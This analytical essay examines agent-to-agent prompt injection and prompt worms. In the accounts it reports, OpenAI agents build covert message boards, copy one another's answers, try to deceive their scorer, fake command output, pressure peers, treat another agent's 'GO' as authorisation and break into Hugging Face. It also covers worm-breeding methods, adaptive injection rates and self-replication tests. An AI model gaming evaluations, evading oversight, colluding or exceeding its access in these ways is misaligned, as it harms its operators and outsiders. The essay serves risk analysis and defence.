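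Attackers were still targeting issue sorters in June. Microsoft (2026) describes an attempt on a copy of a large documentation project, where an AI agent could read the code and propose changes in response to any new issue. The attacker disguised malicious code as a request for a diagnostic feature and gave the agent exact steps for adding it. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test wording before trying it elsewhere, much as Zenity's researchers had tested their posts on a copy of Moltbook's feed.

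### Which cases meet the definition

As far as anyone has established, people directed all of these attacks. An agent delivered the text meant to mislead another agent in some of them but not others.

| Case | What delivered the text | Target | Highest level | Agent-to-agent attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankrbot | A public reply from Grok | Bankrbot | Harmful | Yes |
| hackerbot-claw at ambient-code and Datadog | An account probably run by a person with a language model | Claude | Attempted | Probably |
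| Trivy extension | An add-on that an agent may have published | Developers' coding agents | Attempted | Possibly |
| Cline | An issue, probably from a person | Claude | Harmful, probably | No |
| Nx | Malware | Developers' coding agents | Harmful | No |
| Copied documentation project | An issue from an unknown attacker | An issue-handling agent | Attempted | No sign of a second agent |

The definition separates cases that a defender would treat the same way. 10a Labs made this point about posts on Moltbook. An agent could have opened the issue at Cline with the same result. Eighteen days after Cline removed its issue sorter, hackerbot-claw was opening issues at Datadog for Claude to read.

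## Developers' own agents influencing one another outside the lab

In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing began to exchange answers, hacking tools and orders that no person had written. Some did this on a public website, and others broke into another company's systems. Unlike the attacks on code reviewers and payment bots, these cases had no outside attacker. They fall between a laboratory study and an incident. The agents were working on OpenAI's exercises, but nobody had planned the behaviour and it affected outsiders.

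### Answers posted on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents reached the wiki while doing timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. They were apparently supposed to read web pages but not write to them.

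Four researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, reconstructed what happened from the wiki's edit history and published a report on 4 September. Willison (2026) gives a timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents first tested edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the posts on 2 June. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies whose names started with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

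Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents gave themselves. The number of agents is uncertain because one agent could have used several names. In the posts, the agents shared answers to the tasks and advice on getting around their restrictions.

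Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes posted answers that others used when they later received the same questions. This is better evidence of influence than the thousands of similar posts, which agents running the same model could have written without reading one another's. The copying also went against OpenAI's interests, because a copied answer doesn't show whether the agent could have found it on its own.

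But the researchers could not see the agents' private reasoning, so they could not tell how many agents relied on the posts or whether those agents would otherwise have cheated in another way. It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, may partly explain this. If using the wiki had earned some agents high scores during training, later agents might have gone there without reading any invitation.

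### A message board on OpenAI's own server

The evidence is much stronger for the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because investigators could read the agents' reasoning. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, analysed about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

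From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they could all install software packages from the same server. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could create folders on that server and used a folder's name to ask for help. Others found the message and replied in the same way. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the server.

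Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret codes they were supposed to steal from the programs. They wrongly believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a code this way, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. Others hoped that Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 production workers, the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories.

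The timing suggests that messages on the board drew agents into the attack. Participation was about 20% until an agent confirmed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server. It then rose to over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

Most of these agents were already seeking a way to cheat, so this is not comparable to the infection rate of a laboratory worm. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that none of its models had solved, although those 198 made up only 22% of the test. Wijk and colleagues also had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as trying to help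 their peers. An agent could have several motives.

In the transcripts, agents both copied one another and came up with the same ideas independently. Two agents separately invented a mailbox, a folder for messages to one particular agent, about five hours apart. A later agent wrote in its reasoning that it was adopting the convention after seeing another agent's mailbox. At least three agents seem to have worked out how to fake the output of their own commands before another agent posted a ready-made method on the board. Faked output appeared in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, mostly as small tests.

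Some influence passed through several agents. The agent that had started the board gave its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer assigned work to others, and some of them recruited further agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that came from the newcomer, directly or through other agents. This is the clearest case so far of agents passing on harmful aims to others that then passed them on again. But these agents were delegating parts of a project, whereas a prompt worm copies a fixed text. The number of agents on the board also can't be used to calculate a reproduction number, because one message could reach all of them at once.

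The influence outlasted the agents that began it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found code and stored key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues has weaknesses. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. But the basic finding that agents read and answered one another's messages is secure. In a check of 100 random messages, the analysis traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them.

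### Whether any agent was a target

The break-ins targeted machines and accounts. Besides Hugging Face's servers, the agents took over OpenAI's package server, a computing environment set up by a customer of the cloud company Modal and, later, one of OpenAI's research clusters. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe an attempt to mislead an AI agent at Hugging Face.

The agents did pressure one another, however. Some of their experiments required a volunteer to risk failing its own task, for example by crashing the program it was supposed to attack to see whether a rigged copy would replace that program. Agents seeking volunteers looked for others with little budget left. One agent agreed, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. After another agent told it that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others, it appears to have gone ahead.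 Others persuaded a third agent to end its run early, even though it still had a very large budget. In an earlier experiment, a volunteer tried to force a restart at another agent's urging and never reported back.

A message from another agent could also overcome an agent's doubts about harming outsiders. OpenAI describes an agent that aimed to run code on Hugging Face's system but recognised that its task did not allow this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, one of which was agents adopting goals from one another. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they carried this habit over to settings where they were supposed to work alone.

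These exchanges meet most of the definition of an agent-to-agent attack. One agent's message led another to act against the interests of OpenAI, which operated both, and Hugging Face was harmed. But the agents were taking an internal test with reduced safeguards and were not deployed. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The recruiters also shared the volunteers' aims and often stated the risks openly, so this resembled peer pressure more than fraud.

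In the known case of deception about identity on the board, an agent posted under another's name by mistake and triggered an unwanted action. Other agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, and 19 had published keys for this by the end of 13 July.

A few agents resisted the group. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Like the Claude agents that fought over a test server, they interfered directly with other agents' work instead of misleading them. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

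By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. That number is not a count of attacks on other agents, because an agent can misbehave without affecting another one. For example, Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare portal, which is a website rather than another agent.

In one case, agents' messages probably had no effect on other agents. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it believes were OpenAI's had made unapproved edits and had tried and failed to exploit its public note-taking tool. Other agents left notes about their tasks in that tool. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes the foundation's finding that this "did not appear to turn into coordination". In the cases on DseWiki and OpenAI's server, by contrast,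 other agents found the messages and used them.

### How the cases came to light

OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face, and it discovered its own role only after the attack was over.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance |
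| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The server failed, and staff found that somebody had gained administrator access | Rebuilt the server and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Investigated and connected the two cases the next day |

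Stolen credentials linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI found some of these credentials in files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI might have taken longer to realise that its agents were responsible if they had not gone on to attack its own systems.

The DseWiki posts were public all along, but nobody outside OpenAI is known to have noticed them until late August, except the moderator, who treated them as spam. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If so, the company knew about them more than ten weeks before the researchers' report. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI publicly confirmed the episode on 5 September, the day after Reuters first reported it. OpenAI acknowledged that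 it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. CTech quotes the company as saying that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

Once people knew what to look for, they found more traces of agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, was searching within hours of the report's release. By 9 September, outside researchers had found traces on 12 more websites. Cormac Slade Byrd, who co-wrote the DseWiki report, told Fortune (2026) that these traces pointed to activity both before and after the period his team had first examined. Wikimedia also searched its sites only after hearing about other cases.

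These searches are more likely to find agents that leave obvious traces. DseWiki was nearly dormant and kept old versions of its pages, and many of the agents used names that referred to OpenAI. The same messages would be harder to find on a busy forum, and outsiders could not have found the board on OpenAI's server. Agents in the Hugging Face attack also exchanged some files through outside services. Wijk and colleagues say that agents from other companies have reportedly set up improvised message boards too, but they do not name the companies.

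Developers can search more thoroughly because they have records of their models' reasoning. When OpenAI reviewed one training run after the incident, it found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had increased as training went on. OpenAI had not been monitoring the agents' reasoning during the July tests, but it estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

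## Why tests and incidents differ, and what this implies for near-term risk

In laboratories, prompt worms have spread through as many as 20 agents in a row. On Moltbook, the clearest self-copying message spread one hop beyond the accounts that posted it. The gap between tests and real incidents is smaller for theft, because attackers have already stolen money by deceiving a single agent. Worms may have spread less on real platforms because spreading there is harder, because attackers have easier options, or because few attackers have tried hard. Some worms may also have spread where outsiders can't see them.

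### Worms on a copy of Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how much the platform affects the spread of their texts. The texts had spread well in private conversations between two agents, so they built Clawstagram, a local copy of Moltbook, and tried to breed texts that would spread through public posts. Six agents running Claude and Gemini models had already filled the site with ordinary posts, many of them about consciousness and digital souls.

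Each hop had two stages. In the first, a clean agent browsed the site while the newest post contained the worm and was ranked so that the agent would see it. If the agent copied the worm into SOUL.md or another file, the researchers wiped its context, moved the site forward two hours and let it browse again. In this second stage, the infected agent had to write a post that would infect the next agent.

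Some posts infected the first agent, on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. But the team never found one that also infected a second agent, even when agents had an empty SOUL.md and the worm's only payload was a file with a harmless line of text. One worm was a "Welcome Ritual", a short list of instructions with a sample post to copy. An infected agent instead wrote a long meditation that described the ritual as "the protocol through which verbs propagate fire" and reduced the instructions to a few words in brackets.

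The researchers attribute the failure to agents trusting social media posts less than direct messages, and to other posts on the site influencing what infected agents wrote. Infection from a post was already so difficult that almost any change to the text made it fail.

A worm that did not rely on the agent's own writing did better. It prompted agents to run an installation script that replaced their SOUL.md with an infected one. It completed a hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, but did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5. The team did not test further hops. Every new victim downloads the script from the same web address, so removing the file there would stop the spread.

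Clawstagram guaranteed that agents saw the worm, whereas a new post on Moltbook disappears from the list of newest posts within minutes. But infected agents often recognised the few names on Clawstagram and may have seen no point in posting to them again, which could have slowed the worm. Papadopoulos and colleagues believe that a worm would still spread more easily on Clawstagram than on Moltbook, which is plausible but untested.

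The test also provides little evidence about texts with low success rates. In the private-conversation experiments, the team's breeding method tried each text on only three targets per hop. A similar test on Clawstagram would probably miss a text that infects one reader in a hundred, but a post on a busy site can have hundreds of readers.

### Cheaper ways to attack

An attacker needs a worm only if the target is out of direct reach. On Moltbook, any post can reach any agent, and Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that flooding the site with automated posts may therefore be easier than persuading agents to post. Two accounts there published thousands of posts in a day. Coding agents that work in teams today often share a machine, so an attacker who takes over one already has access to what the others are working on.

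The known thefts and malware campaigns fit this explanation. The person who took the DRB tokens needed one public reply from Grok, and the ClawHavoc attackers uploaded hundreds of similar skills. Making those attacks copy themselves would have added work and another way to fail.

The same researchers describe breeding a worm as relatively expensive, but their settings suggest a modest cost. They usually ran up to 14 generations of nine texts and tested each text over two hops, with three conversations per hop. That makes about 750 short conversations between small models, which a criminal group could easily afford. Refusals were also only a minor obstacle. Claude models declined to write the worms, so the team used Kimi K2.5, and later got Claude Opus 4.6 to help by sending it a few preliminary messages.

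Uncertain results probably deter attackers more than the price does. A text optimized on one model may fail on another, and some attacks, such as stealing secrets from Claude Haiku 4.5, never succeeded. An attacker who wants money has little reason to use such a text instead of a fake skill.

That could change as companies use more specialised agents. If only a few of them read messages from outside, the agent that can make payments may be several hops away, and a worm might be the only way to reach it. A worm is also harder to remove than spam, because defenders have to clean most of the infected agents at about the same time or the rest will reinfect them.

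Incentives matter less when there is no human attacker. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems recruited one another through several hops to help with their tasks.

### Fixed and adapted attacks

Real attackers have also put less effort into the text of their injections than researchers have. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI search company Perplexity and Purdue University, measured how much difference that effort can make. The team collected web pages that a browser agent in real use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Software had flagged most of these pages as suspicious. Three language models then voted on whether each page contained an injection, and 32,187 injections remained after further checks.

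The researchers tested the attacks on 1,024 tasks, most of them based on these real injections. They first tried each injection as it had appeared. If it failed, one language model analyzed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. An attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that it had achieved its goal. Some goals required only a false or altered answer, while others required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message.

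| Target model | Original injection | After adaptation, all goals | After adaptation, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
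| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

Results on the original injections are a poor guide to which models are safe. Kimi K2 resisted those injections almost as well as GPT-5.5 did, but nearly every adapted attack succeeded against it. The last column is the most relevant to theft, because an agent has to take an action before money can move.

Some of the increase comes from having more attempts. If each attempt against GPT-5.5 independently had a 0.49% chance of success, 64 attempts would succeed on about 27% of tasks (1 − 0.9951⁶⁴). The actual figure was 65%, so rewriting the attacks probably helped a great deal. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 5 gives 73%, far above the actual 31%, so the attempts against it were evidently not independent. Attacks probably succeeded quickly on a few tasks and failed with every wording on most of the others.

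Results also depend on how a test defines success. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked another model to judge whether agents had followed the original injections. By this looser standard, Claude Sonnet 5 followed at least 19.74% of them, even though it had recognised those same injections as attacks when asked to look for them. An agent can therefore partly follow an injection without achieving the attacker's goal.

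The researchers' attacker could reset the agent after each failure and read a record of what went wrong, which a stranger on Moltbook can't do. Its texts also reached the agent through web pages rather than from other agents, which may affect how likely a model is to act on them. But a real attacker can get some of the same feedback by installing OpenClaw and practising on it. Zenity's researchers practised in much the same way before their link campaign, and whoever attacked the copied documentation project in June may have been practising too.

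Most of the known attackers apparently did not go to this trouble. The account thehackerman kept posting nearly the same text, whereas the Cline attack, which probably worked, used an issue title that closely resembled one a researcher had already tested. The failures on Moltbook are therefore better evidence about crude attacks than about what a patient attacker could achieve.

### What the public record leaves out

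*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that nobody can read an agent's configuration files through Moltbook. An archive of posts therefore can't show whether an agent rewrote its SOUL.md. This limits what we know about theft more than what we know about worms, because worms have to leave public copies to spread on the site. So hidden activity is a weak explanation for the lack of worms in the Moltbook archive, but a better one for email, Slack and private messages, where a worm could spread without any outsider seeing a copy.

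Few rules require anyone to report an attack of this kind. European data protection law requires companies to report serious leaks of personal data to a regulator. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Neither law covers a private person whose assistant obeyed a stranger's post, and neither routinely makes individual reports public. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on DseWiki only after outside researchers had described it.

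Reporting is also biased in the other direction, because many of the reports on Moltbook and ClawHub come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Attempts therefore get plenty of attention even when they fail. Published cases probably overstate how often attacks matter and undercount the ones that succeed.

### How much 400 failed attempts prove

The search of the Moltbook archive found some 400 authors whose posts seemed to be trying to spread, and no clear case of sustained spread. A simple calculation shows how much such a result can rule out. If each attempt starts a lasting outbreak with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is

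(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. A higher success rate would produce a run of failures this long less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 400 attempts the bound is 0.75%.

This figure is less reassuring than it seems because many of the 400 attempts were not independent. For instance, the seven accounts behind the m/askmoltys invitation used the same text and probably belonged to one person, so their seven failures should count as one.

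Nobody knows how many independent attempts there were, but the bound rises quickly as the number falls.

| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |

(For 20 attempts or fewer, the table uses the exact formula, since 3/n is slightly too high.)

The bound for 400 attempts doubles to 1.5% if the search would have noticed only half of all successful outbreaks. If Crustafarianism counts as a success, the bound is about 1.2%, although people on the wider internet also spread that religion.

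More importantly, the bound applies only if future attackers write texts similar in quality to those already tried and aim them at similar models. That condition can fail badly. Chen and colleagues found that adaptation raised the success rate against Kimi K2 from under 1% to 95%.

Even a rate below the bound could matter if attackers keep trying, because a worm has to succeed only once to reach many agents. If one attempt in 200 started an outbreak, 400 independent attempts would have about a 13% chance of producing none, so a clean record like Moltbook's would not be very surprising. But another 400 attempts would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one.

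The bound also does not apply to how many agents obey a post. The m/askmoltys invitation counts as a failure here because it did not keep spreading, yet some agents apparently did what it asked. A post that tricked 50 agents into paying and then disappeared would also count as a failure.

### When a post would start to spread

For a worm that spreads through public posts, the c in R = c × p is the number of agents that read an infected agent's post, and p is the chance that a reader obeys the post and publishes a copy that works on other agents.

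Public posts can have many more readers than a private conversation. Suppose 10,000 agents are active and a post stays among the newest for one minute. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that agents check the site every 30 minutes by default. At that rate, about 333 agents would see the post. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* gives an interval of about four hours, which would reduce the number to about 42. The table shows R for these two cases and for an agent with five private conversations.

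| Contacts per infected agent | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 5% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 private conversations | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 42 readers | 0.04 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 21 |
| 333 readers | 0.33 | 1.7 | 17 | 167 |

To keep spreading through private conversations, a worm has to persuade more than one agent in five, but with a public post that has 333 readers, one in 300 would be enough. A large audience can therefore make up for agents' distrust of public posts, and the failures on Clawstagram do not rule out a success rate of one in 300.

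The m/askmoltys invitation is better evidence here because many agents on the real site could read it, and its R still stayed well below 1.

The installation script from the Clawstagram tests is more worrying. Its 5% success rate on GPT-5.4 would give an R of 2.1 with 42 readers. That calculation favours the attacker, because agents in the test always saw the infected post, which they might well have overlooked on Moltbook. It also assumes that every agent runs an equally vulnerable model. If only one agent in ten does and the rest are immune, R falls to 0.21.

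The number of readers is also uncertain. The estimate of 10,000 active agents dates from early in the year, and by May the site had over 200,000 agents with a verified human owner, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026). Many of these agents may rarely visit. More agents also write more posts, so each post drops off the list sooner.

Moltbook's posting limits and duplicate check slow some kinds of copying. Laboratory worms kept their instructions intact by copying them exactly, so a stricter duplicate check across accounts would make such worms much less effective. An attacker could vary the wording, but each variation risks weakening the instructions.

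If R rose above 1, owners might have little time to react. With an R of 1.7 and half an hour per generation, one infected agent would lead to about 1,000 new infections in the thirteenth generation, six and a half hours later. Many owners would still be asleep while their agents kept reading the site.

### How worried researchers are

Papadopoulos and colleagues call prompt worms "a real but currently limited threat", noting that the texts often failed on other models and that their written warning worked. They think a very powerful worm in the wild is very unlikely for now, but warn that this could change quickly as networks of agents grow.

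*AgentWorm* gives more reason for concern, since its worm succeeded in most trials and its projected outbreaks reach nearly every agent if owners are slow to react. But the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because *AgentWorm* succeeded most often with malicious skills, which deliver an exact copy of the worm, while the Clawstagram worms had to keep working after each agent rewrote them. *AgentWorm*'s projections also depend on an assumed number of contacts that no study of real agents has confirmed.

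In October, Anthropic published a warning about a different kind of worm, a model that could copy itself onto cheap internet-connected devices and keep running there. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) think small models may be months away from doing this. Like the University of Toronto's prototype, such a worm would break into machines, so it could spread even if every agent ignored injections.

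The team first showed that cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes how they connected 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, to run a 26-billion-parameter model. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a short paragraph of 100 tokens would take over four minutes. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, a botnet called Kimwolf once controlled more than two million devices, mostly of this kind, and the team estimates that in groups of 15 they could run about 133,000 copies of the model.

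In another test, the open model GLM-5.2 had to spread a smaller model across eight emulated Android devices on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. 华尔街见闻 reported that notes left by one generation for the next raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. OpenAI's agents similarly helped later ones by leaving code on a server.

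The task was made easier because the devices had a debugging port that required no password, so the team treats the success rate as an upper bound. Saxton quotes the team's statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also expect such a worm to spread slowly, taking days to double. At three days per doubling, it would take about two months to grow from one device to two million.

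Critics have questioned how new and how urgent this danger is. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and クラウド Watch's *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026) reports accusations that Anthropic was stirring up fear. Ordinary malware has infected cheap devices for years, as Kimwolf shows, but according to Zhou and Freeman, a language model lets malware handle devices its author did not plan for. In their tests, a model with nine billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

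Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also think it is too soon to panic about another study, in which models copied themselves by hacking. One of them nevertheless pointed out how fast the success rate had risen. Within 12 months, it went from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

Government assessments cover parts of the problem. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has assessed prompt injection in general and doubts that it can be completely fixed. In RepliBench, an older evaluation from the UK's AI Security Institute, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the skills needed for self-replication. They found no credible threat at the time, but the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving rapidly. The later results in Live Science and from Anthropic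 have made the finding of no credible threat out of date. RepliBench also did not measure whether one agent could persuade another to pass on a message, so it provides no estimate of the risk from prompt worms.

### Theft without a worm

A single malicious message that works once is a more immediate danger to an agent's owner than a worm. The attacks on Bankrbot and Cline happened in real deployments, and neither depended on a worm.

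The number of victims depends on how many agents read the message and how many of them obey it. If 1,000 agents had visited Zenity's link and read an injection as effective as the unadapted ones in *BrowseSafe++*, between 5 and 40 of them would have done what the attacker wanted. The much higher rates for adapted attacks don't apply, because the researchers adapted each text to one model and one task. An attacker targeting many strangers' agents would not know which models they ran or what they were doing.

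The money at risk depends more on which agents are attacked than on how many. Many Moltbook agents probably have nothing worth stealing, while a single payment bot may control a large balance. An attacker can target that bot, learn which model it uses and practise on a copy. This makes adapted attacks much more relevant, and even Claude Sonnet 5's low rate of 7.90% would be a serious risk for an agent with a large balance.

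Filters can help, but false alarms limit their use. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of harmless pages, depending on the format, and the best general model they tested flagged about 14%. In the longest Moltbook archive, only about 3.5 posts in 1,000 matched an injection pattern. At a false alarm rate of 7.40%, a detector would flag about 74 harmless posts for every three or four attacks it could catch. That might be acceptable on a social network, where an agent loses little by skipping a post, but an agent that handles its owner's email can't skip that many messages.

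Limits on what an agent can do avoid this problem. A spending cap reduces the loss from a theft no matter how convincing the message was. It does little against a worm that only gets agents to repost it, and protecting the start-up files is more useful there. An owner who has taken only one of these precautions may still be exposed to the other kind of attack.

The two risks are also connected, because a worm can make a theft worse without becoming self-sustaining. When R is below 1, each agent an attacker tricks directly leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) victims in total. Tricking 100 agents would therefore produce about 200 victims if R is 0.5 and 1,000 if R is 0.9. In both cases the outbreak dies out, and someone searching the archive later might record it as a failed worm.
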